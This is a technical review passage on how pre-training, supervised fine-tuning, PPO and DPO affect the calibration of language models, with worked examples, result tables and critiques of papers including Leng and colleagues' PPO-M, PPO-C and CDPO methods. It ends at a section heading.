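Each method's effect on calibration depends on the model it starts from, and all of them build on a pre-trained model. Pre-training uses the same log loss as SFT, so the two-illness example suggests that pre-trained models should be calibrated when the answer is a single token, as it was in that example. Real answers can take many tokens and be worded in many ways, but the loss scores one token at a time, so a low loss on "Mary" and "Shelley" doesn't obviously make a model calibrated about who wrote a novel.

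*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple) offers an explanation of why a pre-trained model's calibration on next tokens often extends to the meaning of its answers. The paper tests this explanation on many models, measuring confidence from sampled answers.

### From token loss to calibrated answers

Take all the questions on which a model's most common answer has a confidence of $c$, and suppose that this answer is right on a share $a$ of them. A simple adjustment is to multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^\tau$ and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1. The average loss on these questions then changes by

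$$\log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$. If the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, the slope is 0.1, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The best value is −0.44, which reduces the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by 0.023 per question. If $c = a$, the slope is zero and, because the expression is convex, no $\tau$ lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence in its most common answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, even one that varies with the level of confidence. The theorem doesn't cover the probabilities of the less common answers.

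The next step is to assume that a pre-trained model has no such adjustments left to make, because training would already have found any improvement that was easy to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a related claim about networks that minimise their loss exactly within a slightly larger family of networks, but nobody has proved the assumption for the way developers actually train language models.

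A model writes one token at a time, so to give "Mary Shelley" less often it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before it has written any answer. To do this, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to give its most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has this estimate at the start and at each later token, a small circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities from the original ones. This shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, but not that training will learn it. Their main claim is therefore a conjecture that a model trained on log loss will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

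To test the conjecture, they trained LoRA adapters, small add-on modules that leave a model's own weights unchanged, to output the distribution of the model's final answers without any intermediate steps. They did this for five Qwen2.5 models and three styles of response on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Where the adapter reproduced the distribution closely, the model had a low calibration error. The adapters reproduced the distribution poorly for responses with written reasoning, and also for full-sentence answers from the smallest model. The results support the conjecture, but they consist of only 15 data points from one model family and one question set.

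### What the evaluations found

The main experiment consisted of over 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the question sets were mathematical (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two were factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question, asking for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, reasoning followed by an answer. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

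Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or in a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and even on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be difficult. More accurate pre-trained models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

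The label "instruction-tuned" covers several kinds of training, so comparing an instruction-tuned model with its pre-trained version can't show which stage harmed calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage: Mistral-7B as pre-trained, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since pre-training and SFT both apply log loss to the answer and DPO doesn't. But the comparison covers only one lineage, with one SFT dataset and one DPO recipe, so it shows that SFT can avoid the loss of calibration seen after DPO, not how often it does.

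### Why reasoning first can produce underconfidence

On GSM8K, pre-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Suppose a model solves each problem in 70% of its attempts and its wrong answers vary widely. The most common of 50 sampled answers is then almost always right, so accuracy is close to 100% while confidence is only about 0.7.

By the formula above, the slope is about −0.3 when $c = 0.7$ and $a$ is near 1, so the model could lower its loss by raising the probability of its most common answer. But to do so it would have to predict, before writing the first step, which answer most of its attempts will reach. On a hard problem it can determine that only by working through the steps, so the adjustment isn't easy to learn and the argument for calibration no longer applies. The same pre-trained models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer at once,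 so the miscalibration isn't caused by the mathematics itself.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so reasoning doesn't always shift confidence in the same direction. The direction can also depend on how confidence is measured, because a model that has written out a solution may give the final answer token a probability near 1. Its answer probability can then be too high on the same questions where its sampled-answer confidence is too low.

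### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

The calibration gap between pre-trained and instruction-tuned models is large on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured it for six models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They used the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option and computed ECE over all four options. To separate the effects of training and prompt format, they ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's text.

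| Model | Pre-trained ECE | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 without the template and to 0.220 with it, so most of the increase came from training. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 72% without the template and 73% with it, which by itself would tend to lower the ECE of an overconfident model. These are released models, though, so their scores reflect everything the developers did after pre-training.

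Pre-trained models were also miscalibrated by some measures. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage confidence in each option, the average ECE was 0.39 for pre-trained models and 0.61 for tuned models with the template. For self-evaluation confidence, the figures were 0.10 and 0.29. The theoretical argument does not cover stated confidence. Tuned models also gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own. Moving the same answer from the user's message to the assistant's raised self-evaluation confidence by 16 percentage points on average.

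*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed LLaMA-7B through SFT and then PPO. The model had only been pre-trained before SFT, which ran for three epochs (passes through the data) on instructions. The paper measured ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. SFT generally raised ECE, and later epochs usually raised it further. However, after one epoch on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, ECE on MMLU was lower than before fine-tuning. It then rose quickly in later epochs.

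They then applied PPO to a model fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses. Three epochs of PPO brought no significant further rise in ECE, but this does not show that PPO is harmless. The run trained only LoRA adapters, and the effect may have been small because this limited the update. In the same experiments, LoRA also made SFT much less damaging, with additional epochs often changing ECE by only about 0.001.

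Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on the same amount of OpenAssistant data in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. An OpenAI model had generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 175 hand-written tasks, and the responses in Alpaca were much more alike than those in OpenAssistant. Zhu and colleagues attribute the greater harm to this lack of variety. The datasets also differ in their prompts and style, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a model write the answers. A clean test would compare fine-tuning on answers from people and from a stronger model to the same prompts.

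Model-written answers are nevertheless likely to affect calibration. In the two-illness example, a stronger model that always names the more likely illness would label all the ambiguous notes A. SFT on those labels leads to $q = 1$, because the loss now scores how well the model predicts what the stronger model will write.

### Conditions for SFT to calibrate

The maximum-likelihood argument depends on training data that represents the task, and strictly holds only if the training and test data come from the same distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training data is so broad that models behave as if they had trained on each of the question sets. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a test built from common human misconceptions. SFT is more likely to violate this condition because instruction datasets are far smaller and narrower than pre-training data. Where the labels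 represent the task, SFT can repair a model's calibration after reinforcement learning, as Xie and colleagues report.

The choice of fine-tuning data can change calibration a great deal, even with the same loss function. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU. They repeated every run with label smoothing, which makes the training target slightly less certain. At a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target gives 90% of the probability to the token in the training answer and spreads the other 10% evenly over the vocabulary.

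| Model | ECE after Alpaca (with smoothing) | ECE after Tulu 3 (with smoothing) | ECE after OpenHermes (with smoothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 (0.094) | 0.096 (0.028) | 0.071 (0.014) |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 (0.073) | 0.050 (0.012) | 0.038 (0.016) |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 (0.125) | 0.341 (0.020) | 0.353 (0.016) |

LLaMA3-8B's ECE was three times as high after fine-tuning on Alpaca as after fine-tuning on OpenHermes, though its accuracy was nearly the same (64% and 65%). Gemma2-2B's ECE was high with every dataset. Label smoothing lowered ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. In the two-illness example, with a vocabulary of A and B, smoothing would move the optimum from 0.70 to 0.68, so it would slightly worsen the calibration of a model already at the calibrated optimum. Its large benefit here means that ordinary SFT had left these models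 overconfident on MMLU.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the fine-tuning data and the test data. Fine-tuning can make a model's internal features more alike, which loosens a theoretical upper limit on calibration error under a change of data. A looser limit allows a larger error but doesn't require one, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Training also has to stop before the loss on new questions starts to rise. Suppose a model answers two-option questions and gets all the training questions right but only 80% of new ones. If its confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.98 on both sets, the training loss falls from 0.22 to 0.02, while the loss on new questions rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who watches only accuracy will see nothing wrong. Developers of language models usually watch the loss on held-out text and stop before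 it rises, whereas classifier training often continues for as long as it doesn't hurt accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this difference is why pre-trained language models are more reliably calibrated than image classifiers.

SFT also worsens calibration when it uses questions that the model can already answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted the questions of OpenBookQA, a science test, into those Llama3-8B already knew and those it didn't, then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized mixtures of the two. Mixtures with more known questions led to worse calibration, both on OpenBookQA and on two other tests. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. Once a model answers a question correctly, training can only reduce the loss on that question by raising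 the model's confidence. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the model trained only on unknown questions.

After ordinary SFT on five narrow tasks, the ECE of Llama3-8B ranged from 0.095 to 0.205. If the errors were all overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is at least 96% on every task. Two of the tasks used the same test, Winogrande, but one had 580 training examples and the other had 2,258. The larger training set gave a lower ECE (0.148 against 0.205), but by this calculation only accuracy improved, and average confidence was about 99% in both cases. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the overconfidence may predate these runs.

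Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues had more success when they kept all the data and applied label smoothing only to questions the model seemed to know at that point in training. This lowered ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.025 and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.6%.

SFT also changes how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers translation, question answering and mathematics, with six models and 12 confidence scores. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. The ratio got worse after SFT in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, and it could drop by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

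The near-even split may come from how the scores were counted rather than from an unpredictable effect of SFT. Average token probability and average token entropy changed in opposite directions in all 18 combinations of model and task, usually by almost the same amount. Entropy is high when a model is unsure, so this pattern would appear if entropy had been used as a measure of confidence without reversing its sign. Several other scores follow entropy, which would produce a roughly even split whatever SFT did. Average token probability, for which a higher value clearly means more confidence, ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations. Four of the five declines were on GSM8K.

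## PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots calibration on the same subset of MMLU for GPT-4 before and after post-training. OpenAI took the probability the model gave to each letter (A, B, C or D) as its confidence in that option. ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

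If the subset was about as hard as the full MMLU, the post-trained GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is roughly as bad as that of a model that always gives one option a probability of 1. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the full test correctly. For an always-certain model with that accuracy, the probabilities of the chosen options, a quarter of the total, would be too high by 0.136. Those of the other three quarters would be too low by 0.045 on average, so the ECE would be 0.068. Even this model's ECE is small because the measure averages over all four options, including the three given a probability of 0.

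The second plot is labeled "model=ppo", but the comparison can't isolate the effect of PPO. OpenAI says it fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training against a reward model built from people's choices. It gives no details of the training method, so the comparison also includes the effect of any SFT done before PPO. Some of the reward came from GPT-4 classifiers that graded responses to safety-related prompts against written rules. A loss of ability probably doesn't explain the difference in calibration, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried.

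Later comparisons found the same pattern in open models. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the token probabilities of the Llama-2-70B chat model were generally worse calibrated than those of the pre-trained model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern on MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B and several of its post-trained versions, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it in six other models. These comparisons also combine several stages of training.

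Calibration error varies a great deal between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct.

### Repairing the error with a temperature

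Some of this miscalibration is easy to reverse. Dividing a model's token scores by a temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the model less certain without changing how it ranks the options. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Anthropic's researchers tried this on a model they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model looked very miscalibrated at first, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on all three evaluations. They called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature can't repair.

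The two-illness example suggests why one temperature can work for many questions. Suppose a model starts out calibrated, with a probability $q$ for illness A on notes where A is right a share $q$ of the time. With a right-or-wrong reward, A earns $2q-1$ more than B on average. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ therefore leads to log odds of

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}.$$

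When $q$ is not too far from 0.5, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is close to $2(2q-1)$, so training multiplies the log odds by roughly $1 + \frac{1}{2\beta}$ whatever the question. A temperature of that size divides them again. At $\beta = 1/3$ it is 2.5:

| Calibrated probability at the start | After training | After training, at $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

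The correction is nearly complete for the first two rows and slightly too strong for the third. It depends on a reward that tracks correctness and a penalty that keeps training from pushing the probabilities to 1. Without the penalty, the first two probabilities would both reach 1, and changing the temperature could not separate them again.

Later work has qualified the finding in two ways. First, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) observes that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, and so predicts a separate temperature for each token. It reports improvements of 10 to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Second, a temperature that corrects the answer probability may not change how confidently the model words its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models still preferred expressions of certainty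 to expressions of doubt at the highest temperature available.

### Stated confidence in chat models

Companies often don't release the token probabilities of their chat models, so Tian and colleagues tested whether the models' stated confidence could be used instead. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat factual questions from TriviaQA, SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA. They compared stated confidence with sampled-answer confidence, using ten samples per question. Their ECE squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so its values aren't comparable with the others in this section.

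Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampled answers in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and the three exceptions all involved Claude models. The ECE of stated confidence fell further when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 for sampled answers, 0.201 for stated confidence with one guess and 0.056 with four. Asking the model to reason first didn't help.

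Fitting a temperature to the sampled-answer confidence helped less than it had in Anthropic's experiment. For ChatGPT, it lowered ECE from 0.256 to 0.180 on SciQ and from 0.451 to 0.317 on TruthfulQA. One reason may be that when all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 1, and rescaling leaves it at 1.

Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in models that had already gone through RLHF, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated. Their results don't show whether RLHF improved or worsened the calibration of stated confidence, which would require comparing the same model before and after RLHF.

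### Before and after PPO and DPO

Leng, Huang and colleagues made that comparison in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), using two pairs of released models. One pair was a Llama3-8B SFT model and its PPO-trained successor. The other was the SFT model Tulu-2-7B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO models gave mostly high ones.

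Confidence ratings rose under two different algorithms, although two model pairs are a small sample and higher ratings aren't a problem if accuracy rises as much. Both algorithms trained the models on human-style preferences, so Leng and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward.

### How reward models score confident wording

They used RewardBench, a collection of nearly 3,000 pairs of responses with one response in each pair labelled as better. They added a random confidence rating to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low, and a prompt that explained the scale. They then compared the scores that each of two reward models gave the responses. ArmoRM was built for use in reinforcement learning, while Tulu-2-DPO-7B's score was its implied reward.

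| Share of pairs in which | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| the better response scored higher, with no confidence attached | 92% | 75% |
| the better response scored higher with high confidence than with low | 97% | 60% |
| the worse response scored higher with high confidence than with low | 87% | 59% |
| the worse response with high confidence outscored the better one with low | 59% | 36% |

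The third row is evidence of bias, because the responses there are the worse ones of their pairs, yet ArmoRM scored the confident version higher in 2,598 cases and the unconfident version higher in only 374. The second row isn't evidence of bias on its own, because a good response deserves high confidence. The last row shows the practical effect of the bias. With the wrong ratings attached, ArmoRM scored the worse response higher in 59% of pairs, up from 8%. For the DPO model, the share rose from 25% to 36%, so its bias was much weaker.

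A reward model can give answers lower scores for expressing certainty as well as for expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, whose average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers expressing certainty and −1.86 for answers expressing doubt. The low score for doubt is what one might expect if raters dislike hedging. In the same research, people relied on plain answers 86% of the time, on answers expressing certainty 89% of the time and on answers expressing doubt 10% of the time. A language model trained on this reward model's scores would mostly learn to leave out expressions of doubt.

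### From a biased reward to an overconfident model

PPO can turn such a bias into overconfidence even when the answers don't change. In the earlier example, illness A is right 70% of the time on certain notes. If the model always answers A and adds a confidence rating, it might write 5, 7 and 9 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 after SFT, so that its average rating of 7 matches its accuracy. The reward model in this example adds 0.1 to the score for every extra point of confidence.

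At first, the expected score corresponds to a rating of 7, so "A, 9" has an advantage of +0.2, "A, 7" has zero and "A, 5" has −0.2. All three give the same answer, so the update can only move probability from 5 to 9, regardless of the patient's true illness. As 9 becomes more common, the expected score rises and the advantage of 7 also turns negative.

With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model writes 5, 7 and 9 with probabilities of 0.015, 0.15 and 0.83. The average rating is now 8.6, and accuracy is still 70%. Without the penalty, the model would always write 9, even if the bonus were 0.01 per point instead of 0.1. With no bonus, the reward wouldn't raise or lower the rating. So the reward model determines whether stated confidence rises or falls, and maximisation determines by how much.

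### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. PPO-M (PPO with calibrated reward modelling) fine-tunes an existing reward model before PPO begins. It takes pairs of responses that differ clearly in quality and makes two copies of each response, one with a high rating $h$ and one with a low rating $l$. With $R$ for the reward model's score, $y_c$ for the preferred response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

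$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards high confidence on good responses, and the second rewards low confidence on bad ones. The method needs no answer key because it uses the preference label in place of correctness. After this training, the Llama3-8B reward model scored rejected responses higher when low confidence was attached to them than when high confidence was. It could still tell preferred from rejected responses when no confidence was attached.

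### PPO-C: adjusting the reward during training

PPO-C (PPO with calibrated reward calculation) leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line before scoring, so the reward model can't react to it. The resulting score $\hat r$ is then compared with a running average $m$ of recent scores, and the final reward depends on the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - m)(s - 0.5).$$

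Suppose $m$ is 1. A response that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.6 if it is 0.3. A response that scores 0 receives −0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and 0.4 if it is 0.3. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the response is better than average.

This reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so the best policy is to state full confidence whenever the expected score is above the average and none whenever it is below, as with the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Similarly, PPO-M's loss only trains the reward model to order high and low ratings, not to favor a 7 for a response with a 70% chance of being right. Any calibration the two methods achieve depends on stopping training well before the optimum.

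The running average also causes a problem because the reward model's scores for different prompts may not share a scale. The model is trained on pairs, so it learns how responses to the same prompt compare. A weak answer can therefore score above the average if its prompt generally gets high scores.

### Results

The experiments started from SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and used 20,480 prompts. None of the prompts for ordinary PPO asked for a confidence rating. For PPO-M, PPO-C and a control run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. The control run used the original reward model. The table shows averages of Leng and colleagues' results on six test sets, for models that answer without reasoning first. ECE is calculated from the models' stated confidence.

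| Training | Llama3-8B: ECE | Accuracy | Mistral-7B: ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.426 | 51.5% | 0.396 | 55.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.411 | 54.1% | 0.401 | 55.7% |
| PPO with confidence requests (control) | 0.459 | 53.8% | 0.411 | 55.4% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 54.4% | 0.327 | 55.7% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 53.6% | 0.353 | 55.1% |

Leng and colleagues' results only partly support their summary that ordinary PPO leads to higher ECE and lower AUROC than SFT. On Llama3-8B, ECE fell on four of the six test sets. On Mistral-7B, it rose on five, but never by more than 0.017. The fall on Llama3-8B is due more to better answers than to better judgement of which answers are right. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, while average stated confidence, estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from 94% to 95%.

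The control run hurt calibration more. By the same calculation, Llama3-8B's average stated confidence was 99.7%, so the model rated itself 10 out of 10 almost every time. On GSM8K's math problems, where it answered 10% of questions correctly, its AUROC was exactly 0.5. As the worked example predicts, confidence ratings rise to the top of the scale once PPO samples them and a biased reward model scores them.

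Both remedies lowered ECE on both models, reduced accuracy little or not at all, and kept most of PPO's gains on two tests of general conversation. But the confidence ratings were hardly better at separating correct from incorrect answers. With PPO-M, the average AUROC on Llama3-8B was 0.556, compared with 0.551 after SFT, and on Mistral-7B it fell from 0.550 to 0.516. The methods mainly lowered the models' stated confidence, which remained too high. Even with PPO-C, Llama3-8B had a stated confidence of about 87% and an accuracy of 54%.

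### The extension to DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to retrain, so Leng and colleagues added the two terms of PPO-M's loss to the DPO loss, with DPO's implied reward in place of $R$. They called this CDPO (calibrated DPO) and applied it to a version of Mistral-7B that had already gone through DPO. As a control, they continued ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs, without the confidence terms.

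Without reasoning, the DPO model had an average ECE of 0.395, almost the same as its SFT predecessor. CDPO lowered it to 0.264 and raised accuracy from 55.7% to 56.4%. However, the control run reached an ECE of 0.325 with the same accuracy as CDPO, so more than half of the ECE improvement came from the additional preference data. Unlike PPO-M, the confidence terms in CDPO also improved average AUROC, which rose from 0.553 to 0.609 but fell slightly in the control run. On SciQ, CDPO raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.097.

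### The reward model's part and the part of maximisation

The control run and PPO-M used the same algorithm and the same kind of prompts but different reward models. Replacing the biased reward model lowered average ECE by 0.084 on both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. This is the best available estimate of how much the reward model contributed to overconfidence in stated ratings, though it also includes the effect of actively pushing towards low ratings on bad responses. A larger part of the overconfidence existed before PPO, since both models had an ECE of about 0.4 after SFT.

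The answer probability can become overconfident even if the reward model has no bias towards confident wording, because the reward model still gives better answers higher scores and PPO maximises the score. The same can happen with a right-or-wrong reward. PPO doesn't always cause overconfidence, since it can also maximise a proper scoring rule, and a short or restricted run may change little, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-7B. The rise in GPT-4's ECE is consistent with maximisation causing overconfidence, but OpenAI didn't vary the reward, and Leng and colleagues measured only stated confidence. To separate the effect of maximisation from that of reward model bias, someone would have to run PPO with the original and the retrained reward model and compare the token probabilities of both resulting models with those of the SFT model.

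## DPO and the loss of calibration after preference training

Leng and colleagues' results for DPO concerned stated confidence, but DPO can also change the answer probability, because its loss acts directly on the probabilities of outputs. In the two-illness example at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO raised the probability of an answer that is right 70% of the time to nearly 100%. That example has only two possible outputs, whereas a real model has a huge number and DPO compares just two of them at a time.

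### How DPO can make a preferred answer less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of $R_w$ to $R_l$. Doubling the preferred output's probability and halving the rejected output's therefore lowers the loss by the same amount as halving the preferred output's probability and cutting the rejected output's to an eighth of its original value. In the second case, both outputs become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to outputs that the judge never evaluated.

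That probability doesn't spread evenly. Consider a gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected output. It reduces the score (logit) of that output by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and raises the score of every other output by $\eta$ times that output's own probability. The likeliest output therefore gets the largest increase. Here is one step with $\eta = 1$ and four possible answers, of which the judge rejected D:

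| Answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 |
| D (rejected) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 |

D's probability falls by less than 0.04, but A's rises by 0.11 because B and C also lose probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and use it to explain why prolonged DPO can make even the preferred outputs less likely.

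DPO also pushes the preferred output up. Suppose the judge preferred C. If both pushes act with equal strength at the same point in the text, the increases for A and B cancel, and C's probability rises to 0.24. But real answers have many tokens, and after the first token where two answers differ, the pushes act on different contexts. They then affect other contexts through the network's shared parameters, not necessarily with equal strength. If the push for C is a fifth as strong as the push against D in one of those contexts, C's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.093 and A's rises to 0.68. The DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ still falls, from 0.693 to 0.633, because C is now 6.9 times as likely as D instead of twice as likely.

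Squeezing makes the model more confident in its most likely answer, regardless of how judges rated that answer, but only when the rejected output is one the model would rarely give. If the judge had rejected the most likely answer, its probability would have fallen. The risk is therefore greatest when the preference pairs come from other models, whose outputs have low probability under the model being trained.

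### Preference collapse in multiple-choice answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence of DPO models to *preference collapse*. A model's preference has collapsed when it favours the preferred output more strongly than the judges do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > \Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

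where the right-hand side is the share of judges who prefer $y_w$. If 70% of judges prefer one answer and the model makes it 19 times as likely as the other, the left-hand side is 0.95 and the preference has collapsed. Squeezing is compatible with this, since the left-hand side can rise while both probabilities fall.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse extends to pairs the model never saw in training, and from there to multiple-choice questions. When the model has to reply with one letter, it puts most of its probability on a single option even if that option is wrong. This is plausible, but they don't test it by measuring collapse on preference pairs and relating it to ECE. A model can also collapse without becoming overconfident. If judges prefer an answer 70% of the time but it is right 95% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.95 has collapsed but is calibrated.

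They tested four released models on 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA, using the probability of the most likely answer letter as the model's confidence. ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, a version of Meta's Llama that the Allen Institute for AI post-trained, had an ECE of 0.195 and an accuracy of 62%. If all of that error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 82%.

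Xiao and colleagues measure the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu after pre-training, SFT and DPO. For the other three models, they report results only for the final version. They describe pre-trained models as typically well calibrated and preference-trained ones as poorly calibrated. They chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and passed over Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it did decently in their tests, yet they call the problem universal.

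Two of the four labels are also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, but they describe only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user conversations, which would be SFT. Their link for Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu leads to the final release, which was trained after DPO using reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. That leaves Olmo2-7B and Mistral-7B as the clear DPO cases.

### When calibration can return without a loss of accuracy

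Repairing calibration is easy if accuracy doesn't matter, since a model that gives each of four options 25% is perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues therefore ask how accurate a model can be while its ECE is zero. Let $a^*$ be the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach with a given architecture and training method. A model whose accuracy $a$ is at or below $a^*$ is in the *calibratable regime*, and a model above $a^*$ is in the *non-calibratable regime*. Their bounds are

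$$0 \le \text{ECE} \le 2(a^* - a) \quad \text{if } a \le a^*,$$
$$0 < \text{ECE} \le 2(a - a^*) \quad \text{if } a > a^*.$$

If $a^*$ is 60%, a model with 55% accuracy can have an ECE of zero, and the upper bound is 0.10. At 80% accuracy, the ECE must be above zero and the upper bound is 0.40. ECE here is the classwise version, which averages the gaps for all four options.

The proof of the upper bound starts from the best calibrated model and changes its answers on just enough questions to reach accuracy $a$. On each of these questions, the probabilities of the four options change by at most 2 in total, or 0.5 when averaged over the options, so the bound is four times looser than necessary. The bound also applies only to a model built this way, so a badly trained model of the same accuracy can have a higher ECE.

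The strict inequality in the second line follows from the definition of $a^*$ as the highest accuracy a calibrated model can reach. The theory doesn't establish how far above zero the ECE must be, or the value of $a^*$ for any real model. The proofs assume a model that can represent any distribution, and such a model could be both fully accurate and calibrated by giving each right answer a probability of 1. The threshold must therefore come from limits on what real training can achieve. The limit is clear in the two-illness example, where $a^*$ is 70% on notes that don't distinguish the illnesses, and a model can exceed it only by memorising patients.

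### Two fine-tuning remedies

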